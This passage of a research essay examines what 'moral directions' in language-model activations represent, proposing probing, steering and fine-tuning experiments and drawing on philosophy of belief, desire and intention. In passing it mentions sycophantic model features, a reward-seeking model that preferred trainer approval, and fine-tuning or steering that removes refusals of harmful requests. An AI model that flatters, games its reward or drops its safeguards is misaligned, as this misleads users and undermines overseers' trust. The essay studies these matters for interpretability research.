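Harding draws three criteria from these debates. For hidden states to represent a property, they must carry information about it, the model must use that information for its task, and the states must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding illustrates the third criterion with BERT rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if it has a state that can be wrong about a word's part of speech.

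A probe can test for information. The information that a hidden state h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before we see the hidden state and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the acts in a set are wrong, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so an error of 0.3 bits would show that the states carry at least 0.7 bits about wrongness. They would carry just as much about what is forbidden if the same acts were forbidden.

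To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding would remove all the information about it that any plausible probe could read, leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and see whether the model does its task worse. This is difficult because the same hidden state can carry information about several properties. If a model represents wrongness partly by representing badness, we may not be able to remove one without the other.

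*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider the criterion redundant for states that represent truth, since any such state could give a sentence the wrong truth value. The criterion is still very useful for a moral direction, because the five views differ on which readings are mistakes.

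Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees and can be adapted to wrongness. Accuracy means getting clear cases right, but rival properties tend to coincide in those cases. Statements that everyone agrees are true are usually easy to verify online, and acts that everyone agrees are wrong are usually forbidden. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested truth probes that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%.

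A test for coherence would have revealed this failure, because coherence requires consistent readings for a sentence and its negation, and similar readings for sentences that mean the same thing. A direction for wrongness should respond equally to "mocking a crying child" and "making fun of a child in tears", and should not respond to a sentence about someone who decided *not* to rob a shop.

A direction is uniform if it works across different subjects. A direction for truth is better the more uniform it is, but a direction for wrongness can be too uniform. It should cover theft and cruelty, but not badly cut hedges, which aren't morally wrong. Some existing directions are not uniform enough, and others are too uniform. Reblitz-Richardson found that directions for a single moral concern differed greatly from one dataset to another, while Liga and colleagues' moral directions overlapped heavily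 with non-moral ones.

The use criterion requires the model to use the state as one would use a belief. This is hard to test without knowing the model's aims, because honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs. A kind character and a cruel one could both use a record of which acts are wrong, so good behaviour isn't a reliable sign that a model has such a record.

Chalmers raises a possibility that none of the five views covers, which is that a feature may reflect a character trait rather than a concept. For example, researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. A moral direction could similarly be a tendency to condemn things or hold back, without being about anything. Harding's misrepresentation criterion helps distinguish such a tendency from a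 representation, because a tendency can be harmful but not inaccurate.

Chalmers also argues that finding a concept is not enough to tell us what a system thinks. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. It might have either one as a goal or merely be supposing it. Even a direction that clearly represented wrongness would not by itself show whether the model believes an act is wrong, wants to avoid it, or is only considering the idea.

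## An experiment that would tell the views apart

Wrong acts are usually also forbidden, marked down and refused, so an ordinary set of examples cannot distinguish between the five views. A better set would consist of acts that have some of these properties but not others. No published study appears to have carried out most of this design, but several have tried parts of it.

### Five kinds of request

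The table below gives an invented example in which every item is a request to the same chatbot and 1 means the property is present. One item asks the chatbot to discuss a story in which a boy drowns a puppy. The story involves a wrong act, but the chatbot will readily discuss it, so nothing about the request is forbidden, marked down or refused.

| Request | Wrong | Forbidden | Marked down | Refused | Invented reading |
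|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss a story in which a boy drowns a puppy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Explain a harmless topic that the developer restricts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Check an essay whose author is proud of a mistake in it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Book a table, when the model has no way to do so | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Explain how to boil rice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under each view, the reading should be high wherever that view's column has a 1. If the direction represents wrongness, only the puppy story should give a high reading. If it forecasts refusal, the restricted topic and the booking should. The view about the character's preferences has no column because testing it requires changing the character.

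Suppose the properties simply add up, each with its own weight:

reading = w × wrong + n × forbidden + d × marked down + r × refused

The puppy story gives w = 0.8, the essay gives d = 0.1 and the booking gives r = 0.3. No item is forbidden and nothing else, so the weight for the developer's norms comes from subtraction:

n = 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.1

This direction would mostly track wrongness, with some contribution from refusal.

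Five readings can always be fitted with four weights and a baseline, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the properties add. A request for help with fraud, which has all four properties, would test this. If they add, its reading should be 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.3. If it is 0.8 instead, the direction might respond only to the strongest property.

### How overlap makes the weights unstable

The weight for the developer's norms, n, is the least certain of the four because it depends on the most readings. If each average reading has a standard error of 0.05, then w, d and r, which are each the difference between two readings, have standard errors of about 0.07. Calculating n takes four readings, counting the baseline, so its standard error is 0.10, and an estimate of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from zero. Using a restricted topic that the model slants instead of refusing, as some recent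 Qwen models do with Chinese politics, would reduce this error. Subtracting the essay's reading from that topic's reading would give n directly, with a standard error of 0.07.

Overlap does far more damage when researchers use only ordinary harmful requests. Suppose one group of requests is wrong and always refused, while another is equally wrong and refused 90% of the time. Ignoring the other two properties, the true weights of 0.8 and 0.3 give readings of 1.10 and 1.07. The whole estimate of r comes from the difference between them:

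r = (1.10 − 1.07) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.3

If an error of 0.05 makes the second reading 1.02, r becomes 0.8 and w falls to 0.3, so a direction that represents wrongness would appear to represent refusal.

The rows of the table also differ in topic, and a direction might respond to a topic such as puppies or restaurants. Each row therefore needs items on many topics, each paired with a closely matched item. An especially good match for the booking request is the same request to the same model with a booking tool. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) builds such pairs for harm. In one pair, someone wants a home printer that can produce passable "twenty pound notes", and in the matched version the notes are "stage money".

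### Measuring the labels

Researchers can measure wrongness with ratings from people who don't know what result the researchers expect. Liga and colleagues kept a moral pair only if at least four of five annotators chose the version intended as better, at least four saw a moral standard at stake, and the median moral rating was at least 2 out of 3. For the puppy story, annotators should rate the drowning separately from the request to discuss it.

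The developer's published rules can determine which items count as forbidden, but those rules tend to forbid harmful things. Wu and Wei avoid this overlap by showing the same content twice, once with a policy clause it breaks and once with a clause it doesn't. Only the rule changes, so a difference in readings cannot come from the content. However, the clause is in the prompt, and a model might represent breaking a stated rule without representing its developer's rules.

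Disapproval is harder to measure because judges disagree. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues had three language models judge responses given under pressure to flatter the user. Agreement between the judges averaged only 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ideally, researchers would use the scorer used to train the model and average its scores over several answers to each request. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) similarly trains a probe to predict a prompt's expected reward from the model's internal states.

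Researchers also have to decide which answer the score is for. In the table, "marked down" means that an answer that does what the user asked would score badly. If the label described the model's actual answer instead, the restricted topic would get a 0, because trainers approve of the refusal. The same readings would then give n = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, twice the earlier figure.

The refusal test should have the model answer each request many times. Gondil reports that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40 and 60%, and concludes that models are rarely undecided. But each request came in only three wordings. With one answer per wording, the only possible rates are 0, 33, 67 and 100%, so the gap in the middle comes mostly from the method.

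The experiment also needs separate labels for the request and the response. In one example from Li, Yang and colleagues, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model declines. A probe for harmful requests gives a score of 0.998, while a probe for unsafe responses gives 0.069. Among harmful requests, the second probe separated those that led to unsafe responses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.973. The experiment should avoid a flaw in an earlier version of that study, in which the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels.

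*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* already provides a dataset that includes harmless requests the model refuses. It contains 213 sets of four matched requests. In each set, one request is for information the model cannot have, such as the details of a fictional person, and another is for something unsafe. Each of these has a harmless twin that the model answers. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained on the unsafe requests classified the unanswerable ones with 81 to 86% accuracy, whereas a probe trained on the unanswerable requests classified the unsafe ones with only 58 to 63% accuracy.

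This suggests that a direction built from harmful requests could have a sizeable refusal weight. But the matching is a problem for our purpose, because a request for a fictional person's phone number still resembles an invasion of privacy, and the probe may be responding to that resemblance. A request to book a table is less likely to have this problem.

### Changing the character

To test the preference view, researchers would repeat the whole set while the model plays a villain who enjoys cruelty. Suppose the reading for the puppy story is the sum of a fixed part f and a part p that reflects the character's dislike. If the villain likes cruelty as much as the assistant dislikes it, the reading is f + p for the assistant and f − p for the villain. Readings of 0.8 and 0.5 would give f = 0.65 and p = 0.15, so most of the assistant's reading would not depend on the character. If the villain's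 reading were −0.8 instead, f would be zero.

Each character's choices between tasks can show how strongly it likes or dislikes something, as in the study by Gilg and colleagues. The refusal labels need to be measured again for the villain, who may be willing to explain the restricted topic. Otherwise, a fall in that reading could be mistaken for a change in preference when the model has only stopped refusing.

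### A study that crosses framing with verdict

Shi's October 2026 study uses a real factorial design, but it crosses different properties. Each moral question is about either a rule or the consequences of an act, and the correct verdict is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". For example, one question is about the social rule that you should be careful around unfamiliar animals, and another is about the effects of throwing away rotten fruit. Each of the four cells had 180 training questions and 60 test questions.

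Shi trained one probe for framing and another for the verdict in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each direction had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with its own property and hardly responded to the other.

Balanced cells partly guarantee this result, because when framing and verdict are unrelated in the training questions, information about the verdict doesn't help a probe predict framing. The same model could still yield a direction that mixes the two if the training questions were ones where they usually coincide, as wrongness and refusal do.

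The framing direction may also reflect little more than wording. The probe scored 100% on the test set, but so did a classifier that only counted words. On 32 new questions that Shi wrote by hand, the probe got 19 right, close to the 16 expected from guessing, while a simple keyword search got 24. The benchmark a question came from also partly predicted its framing, because Shi had balanced the cells overall but not within each benchmark.

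The steering result shows that a direction can carry almost no information about a verdict and still change it. The framing direction barely correlated with the verdict, but adding it pushed the model towards "acceptable" for both framings. In a set of questions where a rule and the consequences supported opposite verdicts, it changed three of the ten answers about rules and none of the ten about consequences. Shi takes this as evidence that the effect depends on framing. But the model's score for "acceptable" rose by a similar amount for both, and Shi notes that the unchanged answers may have been too firm to flip.

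### Four questions while steering

To find out what a direction affects, researchers could add it at several strengths and ask four things about the same act:

- Is it wrong?
- Do your developer's rules allow it?
- Would a reviewer mark down an answer that helps with it?
- Would you be likely to refuse to help with it?

Researchers should ask each question in a separate conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next. They should also ask each in a reversed form, as in the reply inversion test, to rule out a general push towards "no". If the direction represents wrongness, the answer about wrongness should start to change at weaker steering than the other answers, and should change the most. Each of the other three views implies the same pattern for its own question.

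Log-odds allow a fairer comparison than counting changed answers, which would understate the effect when a model already answers "yes" 95% of the time and has little room to move. An increase of 1 in log-odds takes a probability from 50 to 73%, or from 95 to 98%. Some questions are also easier to move than others. In Shi's study, the framing direction shifted verdicts by 1.72 on this kind of scale, but two random directions of the same size shifted them by 0.78 and 0.64. Dividing each question's shift by the average shift from random directions would correct for differences in how easily questions move.

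Reblitz-Richardson has in effect run this test for two of the questions by removing the refusal direction and measuring both refusals and moral judgments. In OLMo-3, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the accuracy of moral judgments hardly changed (73% and 75%). In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the refusal direction lowered moral accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. The experiment therefore separated refusal from moral judgment in OLMo-3 but not in Llama-3.1-8B.

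Steering will often change several answers at once. Gilg and colleagues built their preference vector only from choices between tasks, yet steering with it could override refusals and make the model less likely to raise ethical concerns. The order in which answers change and the size of each change are therefore more informative than whether an answer changes.

Even the order can mislead, because a model can infer one property from another. If steering makes an act seem wrong, the model may conclude that it would refuse to help. Gondil found that a model's own harm rating was the best predictor of errors in forecasting its refusals, which fits with models partly inferring refusal from harm, though the correlation was only 0.27. If a model refuses everything above a certain level of wrongness, a small change in perceived wrongness near that level could produce a much larger change in expected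 refusal. Steering would then change the answer about refusal most, even though the direction represents wrongness.

One way to avoid this problem is to use the puppy story. The model already represents the story as something it can discuss, so making the drowning seem worse should do little to make it predict a refusal. For other acts, the prompt could describe a different assistant that answers every request and ask whether that assistant would refuse. A direction for wrongness should have little effect on the answer.

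### Training copies under opposite rules

Steering tests the model as it is. Training lets researchers change the rules and the scores themselves, and an arbitrary rule is best for this because morality has nothing to say about it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models on constitutions with such a rule, which tells them to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. Researchers could train four copies of one model, with the written rule and the scores sometimes in conflict:

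| Copy | The constitution forbids recommending | The scorer marks down recommending |
|---|---|---|
| A | Brie | Brie |
| B | cream cheese | cream cheese |
| C | Brie | cream cheese |
| D | cream cheese | Brie |

If the direction represents the developer's norms, recommending Brie should read higher than recommending cream cheese in copies A and C. If it predicts disapproval, Brie should read higher in A and D. If it represents wrongness, the two recommendations should read about the same in every copy. Training should not teach any copy to refuse questions about cheese, because refusal would then vary with the rule or the score.

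The preference view could fit either pattern, depending on which cheese each copy comes to prefer. To test it further, researchers could use two constitutions from *It's Just a Small Weapon*, one that treats its rules as binding because the constitution assigns them and one that derives them from a pro-American value. They could train copies on each version and then tell them that the developer has withdrawn the rule. The reading should fall if it represents the rule but persist if it represents a preference the model has made its own, especially in the copy that learned a reason for the rule.

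Jiang and colleagues ran a small version of this test, though they did not measure a moral direction. They trained some copies of a model to prefer a word and others to avoid one. The effects were opposite, as the design requires. Putting a preferred word in variable names made a copy write fewer comments, and putting an avoided word there made it write more. In ordinary sentences, the preferred word's reading on the value axis rose about 24 times as much as the readings of other words.

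Zhao and colleagues provide evidence from training in only one direction. Fine-tuning made models accept harmful requests but left their internal harm signal largely unchanged. This adds to the evidence that the signal is not a forecast of refusal. It is weaker evidence against the disapproval view, because a short round of fine-tuning may not have replaced what the models had already learned about how trainers score harmful answers.

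Training can also rotate the direction. Reblitz-Richardson found that training on example answers rotated OLMo-3's moral directions by about 40 degrees, and that later preference training and reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. After such a rotation, a reading along the old direction would be about three quarters as large, even if the model represented the act exactly as before. Researchers should therefore rebuild the direction in each copy, using moral examples unrelated to cheese, and report readings along both the old and new directions.

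### When one direction mixes several properties

The weights in the invented example describe what a direction responds to on average. They don't show whether the model combines wrongness with refusal or the researchers combined them by subtracting one set of items from another.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) show that a model can mix properties that people distinguish. They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad acts and made versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. In people's ratings, morality and grammar were almost unrelated (r = 0.05), but in Qwen2.5-7B's ratings the correlation was 0.46. The model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. The influence ran mostly from morality to grammar, since grammatical errors barely affected the model's moral ratings.

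Removing the moral direction had no reliable effect on moral ratings, so Cho and colleagues used a stronger intervention, reversing each state's reading along the direction. This made the grammar ratings more accurate, which suggests that moral information was interfering with them. It did not affect ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals.

A moral direction can therefore change answers about subjects unrelated to morality, such as grammar. If the answer about the developer's rules changes in the four-question test, that might be the same kind of interference, so researchers should add a question about grammar or price for comparison.

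Researchers could also build a separate direction from each row of the table. Subtracting the average hidden state for the rice requests from the average for the puppy stories gives a direction for wrongness, and doing the same with the bookings gives one for refusal. If steering with the first changes only the answers about wrongness, and steering with the second changes only the answers about refusal, the original direction probably combined two things that the model represents separately. If both change every answer, either the model uses one signal for both properties or it infers each from the other. Prompts that block the inference, such as the one about an assistant that answers every request, could help distinguish these two explanations.

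## Belief, preference or self-prediction

Even if carefully chosen requests showed that a direction represents wrongness, they would not show whether the model believes that fraud is wrong, wants to avoid wrong acts, or predicts that it will avoid them. In Chalmers's example, an AI system that believes banks often deny loans to some group of people would act very differently from one that has this as its goal.

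Chalmers also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which people keep even while asleep. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would lie in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. Steering changes the activations but not the weights, so at most it produces a temporary judgment that an act is wrong. The model's usual view returns when the steering stops, apart from any effect of what the model has already written.

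The difference between belief and preference applies even if it is premature to talk about a language model's beliefs, as some people will think. Chalmers suggests less loaded words, such as "models" and "goals", which apply even to a thermostat that has a model of the room as being at 60 degrees and a goal of 70.

### Where the mistake lies

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) imagines a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. Suppose he buys pears. If the detective writes "apples", the record is wrong. If the man's list says "apples", the mistake is in what he bought. Philosophers say that the record and the list have opposite directions of fit. A belief is like the record because it ought to match the world, while a desire or intention is like the list because the point is to make the world match it.

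Suppose the moral direction gives a high reading for a request, and the model helps anyway. If the reading was a prediction of refusal, the prediction was false. If it was an intention to refuse, the model failed to carry it out. If it was a belief that the request was wrong, it may still be correct, since people often do things they believe are wrong.

Michael Smith turned the idea into a causal test in 1994. Roughly, a belief tends to disappear when a person perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to persist and lead the person to change things. Researchers could apply a version of this to a model by changing the prompt and watching the reading:

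| State | What should change it most directly | What is at fault when state and fact disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that an act is wrong | facts about the act | the belief |
| Preference against the act | instructions about what to want | the outcome |
| Prediction of refusing | evidence about the model's own behaviour | the prediction |
| Intention to refuse | reasons for and against refusing | the model's performance |

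A user might ask a model for help hiding pills in a dog's food. The prompt could reveal that the pills are poison, which is a fact about the act. It could also say that the model hates dogs, which is an instruction about what to want, or include a log in which the model helped with 95 of 100 similar requests. If the direction represents a belief that the act is wrong, it should respond far more to the information about the poison than to the log.

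No single test can distinguish a belief from a preference or a self-prediction, because learning one fact can change several of these attitudes at once. A thirsty person who learns that a glass of water is poisoned stops wanting to drink it, so a preference can respond to evidence much as a belief does. Researchers would have to run all the tests and compare the sizes of the effects.

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives counterexamples to Smith's test. Nicole remains sure of her belief that God exists, even though she admits that the evil in the world makes it appear otherwise. Sue is a fair-weather fan who loses her desire for the 49ers to win once they start losing.

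Sobel and Copp also think the test is circular. A contrary perception drives out a belief only if the person trusts the perception, and that trust is itself a belief. This is a serious problem for a definition of belief, which they take Smith to want, but researchers can still use the test. They can ask the model whether it accepts that the pills are poison, since it might suspect a trick. The counterexamples matter more in practice. A single reading that doesn't change could reflect a stubborn belief, so the test needs to cover many different acts.

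### The attitude that goes with each content

If the direction represents wrongness and its readings follow the evidence about each act, the model has something close to a moral belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also requires a belief to play the right causal role in the whole system, and doubts that internal states count as beliefs if they don't guide behaviour stably across prompts. An ethics direction that reverses when the model plays a game of opposite day would have trouble meeting that requirement.

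Noncognitivist philosophers deny that moral judgments are beliefs, even in people. On their view, someone who calls stealing wrong expresses an attitude against stealing rather than describing it. The moral direction might likewise carry an attitude, while other parts of the hidden state represent the act itself.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found an axis that could serve this role. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took as the axis the direction along which its hidden states varied most. Readings along this axis correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions, at 0.96 with readings along an axis for good and bad words, and at 0.995 with readings along an axis for true and false claims about alphabetical order.

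Lu and colleagues conclude that a single axis represents both "what is good" and "what is true". The 0.995 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because true and false claims form two clusters, and any two axes that separate the clusters well will correlate highly. In many of the tasks, the good or true side also went with an affirmative answer, such as "support" or "yes". The axis may therefore represent something closer to general agreement, which would still be an attitude rather than a description.

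A model might represent its developer's rule as a plain belief, much as a tax lawyer can know a rule thoroughly without thinking that anyone ought to follow it, or it might accept the rule. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) recalls using the phrase "accepting a system of norms" for the state of mind that people express when they make normative claims.

In an abstract for *The Descent of Moral Sentiment*, Birch (2016) writes that Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm, which requires language, from being in its grip, which happens to dogs as well as people. Birch thinks being in the grip of a norm covers a range of cases, from bare tendencies to much more sophisticated ways of guiding action.

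Researchers could test which of these applies by telling a model that its developer has dropped a rule against discussing some topic. A model that only believed the rule was in force would start discussing the topic. A model that accepted the norm would keep following the rule and defend it. A model in the grip of the norm might agree that the rule was pointless but still change the subject.

Expected disapproval is a belief about a score, and its effect on behavior depends on the model's preferences. A student who expects the teacher to dislike an essay might rewrite it, hand it in unchanged or make it worse on purpose. The disapproval view therefore explains why a model avoids low-scoring answers only if the model also prefers approval. Anthropic's reward-seeking model seems to have had that preference.

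The current character's valuation looks like a preference. Gilg and colleagues call their vector evaluative, meaning it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, a model can represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. They require an evaluative representation to predict choices, change when the model's evaluation changes, and alter choices when researchers steer with it.

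A belief about what the character likes could meet all of these conditions. An actor playing a miser can grab at coins without loving money himself, because he knows that the miser loves money and he wants to play the part well.

Telling a model "you adore cheese" changed the vector's readings almost exactly in step with the model's choices, but this can't settle whether the vector represents a preference or a belief about that preference. When a prompt creates a character, telling the character what to want also gives the model evidence about what the character wants. The default assistant is a better subject because its tastes come mostly from training, so a prompt can describe them falsely. Researchers could give it a false log in which it had usually chosen tasks about cheese. The log should change the assistant's belief about its tastes much more than the tastes themselves, although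 a suggestible model might adopt the tastes too.

### Predicting a refusal and intending one

An internal state can cause a model to refuse without representing that refusal. If the direction does have the content "I will refuse", the model could be predicting that it will refuse or intending to.

*A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* illustrates the difference between prediction and intention with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam". A student who hasn't studied might say it as a prediction, while one who plans to hand in a blank page might say it to announce an intention. Anscombe distinguishes the two by how the speaker would justify the statement. The first student would give evidence, such as the unopened textbook, and the second would give a reason to fail, such as wanting to annoy a parent.

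A person can intend to do one thing and predict that they will do the opposite. Someone on a diet might say "I'm not going to eat that cake" and mean it, while expecting to eat it by midnight. A model could likewise intend to refuse a request and predict that it will eventually give in to a persistent user.

David Velleman thinks intentions are a kind of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes his early definition of them as "self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfillment", which also represent themselves as such. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use an insomniac to show why the definition needs the desire. His belief that he won't fall asleep may keep him awake, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. A state in a language model that predicts a refusal and helps cause it could likewise be a self-fulfilling belief without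 being an intention.

Velleman's theory also assumes that we have a general tendency to do what we expect to do. Michael Bratman objected that this tendency would apply to every expectation, so someone who expected to trip over a step would be moved to trip. This sounds absurd for people, but a chatbot's confident predictions about its next word tend to come true. If that were enough for an intention, a model writing a nervous speaker's lines would intend every verbal stumble as much as it intended to refuse a request.

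Other philosophers distinguish intention from belief more sharply. Paul Grice complained that if deciding to do something meant believing, without prior evidence, that you will do it, decisions would be "licensed wishful thinking". Donald Davidson pointed out that a man can intend to make ten carbon copies as he writes while doubting that he is succeeding. Clark takes a position in between in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, holding that anyone who intends to act also believes that they will, but that this belief is no part of the intention. If Clark is right, a model that intended to refuse would have both an intention to refuse and a belief that it would, and researchers might find a direction for either.

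The log of past behaviour would also help distinguish a prediction of refusal from an intention to refuse. If it shows that the model nearly always helps with such requests, the prediction should weaken, but the intention need not, just as a dieter can resolve to skip the cake after a week of eating it. A good reason for refusing, however, should strengthen the intention.

### Whether a belief can move a model by itself

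David Hume's followers hold that no belief motivates anyone without a desire. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* gives a precise version of this view, the belief/desire theory of motivation, in which a person can be motivated to do something only by a desire for some result combined with a belief that doing it will secure that result. Someone might object that people get out of bed when they don't want to, but a Humean can answer that they want something else that getting up leads to, such as keeping a job.

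Most of the views about the moral direction fit this theory easily. A character's preference is already a desire. A belief about a low score needs a wish for approval, and a belief about the developer's policy needs a wish to comply. Accepting a norm seems to include being motivated by it, which is why noncognitivists can agree with Hume. A mere prediction of refusal gives the model no motive at all, even if it helps to cause the refusal. An intention of Velleman's kind includes a desire. (He later replaced the desire with an aim that operates below the level of the person, which many Humeans would probably count as a desire anyway.)

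A moral belief is the difficult case, because researchers seem able to change it and watch the model's conduct change. Someone might argue as follows:

1. The direction represents moral wrongness.
2. The model holds this content as a belief.
3. Adding the direction, and changing nothing else, makes the model avoid an act that it would otherwise have performed.
4. If changing only a belief changes what someone is motivated to do, then that belief motivates without a desire.
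5. Therefore a belief can motivate without a desire, and the Humean theory is false.

The first premise is doubtful, because much of the direction seems to represent general goodness and badness. The second depends on tests that researchers have mostly not run. The third has some support, since adding a harm direction makes chatbots refuse harmless requests. However, steering often changes several things at once.

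Even if the other premises were true, the argument would fail because of the fourth. If you want to stay dry and I convince you that it's raining, you will take an umbrella. I changed only your belief, but your action also depended on your existing wish to stay dry.

A simple model of refusal makes the same point. Let b be the reading along the direction, a the strength with which later layers turn that reading into refusal, and c everything else:

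log-odds of refusing = a × b + c

If a = 3 and c = −2, raising b from 0 to 1 raises the chance of refusal from 12% to 73%. In a copy of the model with a = 0, the same increase in b leaves the chance of refusal unchanged. Steering changes b, but a Humean can say that the desire lies in a.

This defense of the theory has some independent support. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker, who defines a desire for something as a disposition to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Such a disposition could be spread over the weights of many later layers, and a search for a direction in the hidden states would then miss it.

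Training also seems able to change *a* without changing *b* much. This apparently happened when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, and when preference training strengthened the influence of Berg and Kaiser's valence vector.

A model that recognises harm and helps anyway resembles the amoralist, an imaginary person who judges acts to be wrong and doesn't care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains that internalists think a sincere moral judgment always comes with some motivation, and that they generally say the amoralist is impossible. The fine-tuned models are not a clear counterexample to internalism, because it is possible to recognise that something is harmful without judging it to be wrong.

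### Acting for a moral reason

Steering also leaves out the reasons that make an action moral. A surgeon can make a patient's arm rise by stimulating the brain, but the patient hasn't raised it for a reason. Similarly, when researchers add a moral direction, the model may refuse to explain how to boil rice, even though the request gives it no reason to refuse.

The model's explanation doesn't show why it gave an answer. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen along their axis towards a wrong answer, it often produced a tidy argument for that answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". Asked a factual question about frogs and toads, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". The model wrote this reasoning before its answer, but that order doesn't show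 that the reasoning led to the answer.

A better experiment would tell the model that the dog's pills are poison, let the moral reading rise without steering, and check that the model now refuses. Researchers would then run the same prompt again while holding the reading at its value from before the model learned about the poison. If the model went back to helping, the moral state would be a link between the poison and the refusal, which is much closer to refusing *because* the act is wrong.

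Even then, the later layers might contain a reflex instead of a desire. Suppose the prompt explains convincingly that refusing would cause the dog to be poisoned. A model that wanted the dog to live would combine that desire with its new belief and help. A model with only a fixed link from a high reading to the word "Sorry" would still refuse, and it's hard to see why that link should count as a motive.

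### The anti-Humean reply

An anti-Humean can object that it is too easy to find a desire in a. No state of a system has effects without some machinery to produce them. Someone who believes that it's raining, and that rain makes streets wet, will conclude that the streets are wet. This takes a disposition to draw conclusions, but we don't call that disposition a third belief. In the same way, a disposition to avoid whatever one believes to be wrong might be part of holding a moral belief rather than an extra desire. If every such disposition counts as a desire, the Humean theory is true of any system that acts on its beliefs, but only because of how Humeans use the word "desire".

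Many anti-Humeans accept that a desire comes before every normal action. May (2012) writes in *Moral judgment and motivation* that the crucial question for them is whether the desire must also come before the moral belief. Believing that a promise matters might produce a desire to keep it. Researchers could look for this effect in a language model by adding the moral direction at an early layer and checking whether a preference reading changes at a later one.

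A Humean would answer that an older desire to do what is right, stored in the weights, turned the model's new moral belief into motivation. Smith, himself a Humean, objects that good people care directly about things like fairness and the welfare of those they love. He calls it a "fetish" to care only about doing right, whatever that turns out to be. His critics reply that a good person can have both kinds of concern. If someone persuades a model that an act it has never considered is wrong, specific aversions to fraud and cruelty would not make it avoid the act, but a general desire to do right would. A moral belief that motivates by itself would have the same effect, so observing that the model avoids the act can't decide between Humeans and their opponents.

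A more radical reply is that a moral judgment is a belief and a desire at once, which philosophers call a "besire". Humeans have objected that no single state can have both a belief's direction of fit, which is to match the world, and a desire's, which is to have the world match it. Margaret Little answers that the two directions of fit can apply to different contents. Other lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use racism as an example. The belief that racism is wrong comes with a desire for there to be less racism, which is coherent because it isn't a desire for racism to stop being wrong.

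According to the notes, Smith's remaining argument is an appeal to Ockham's razor, because besires don't explain anything that beliefs and desires can't. Lu and colleagues' axis carries both "true" and "good", but this doesn't make it a besire, because agreeing with a claim and liking a thing are different from believing that an act is wrong and wanting to prevent it. Language models also provide some evidence against besires. Fine-tuning on the harm signal removed the motive and left the judgment in place, so the two were probably separate states to begin with.
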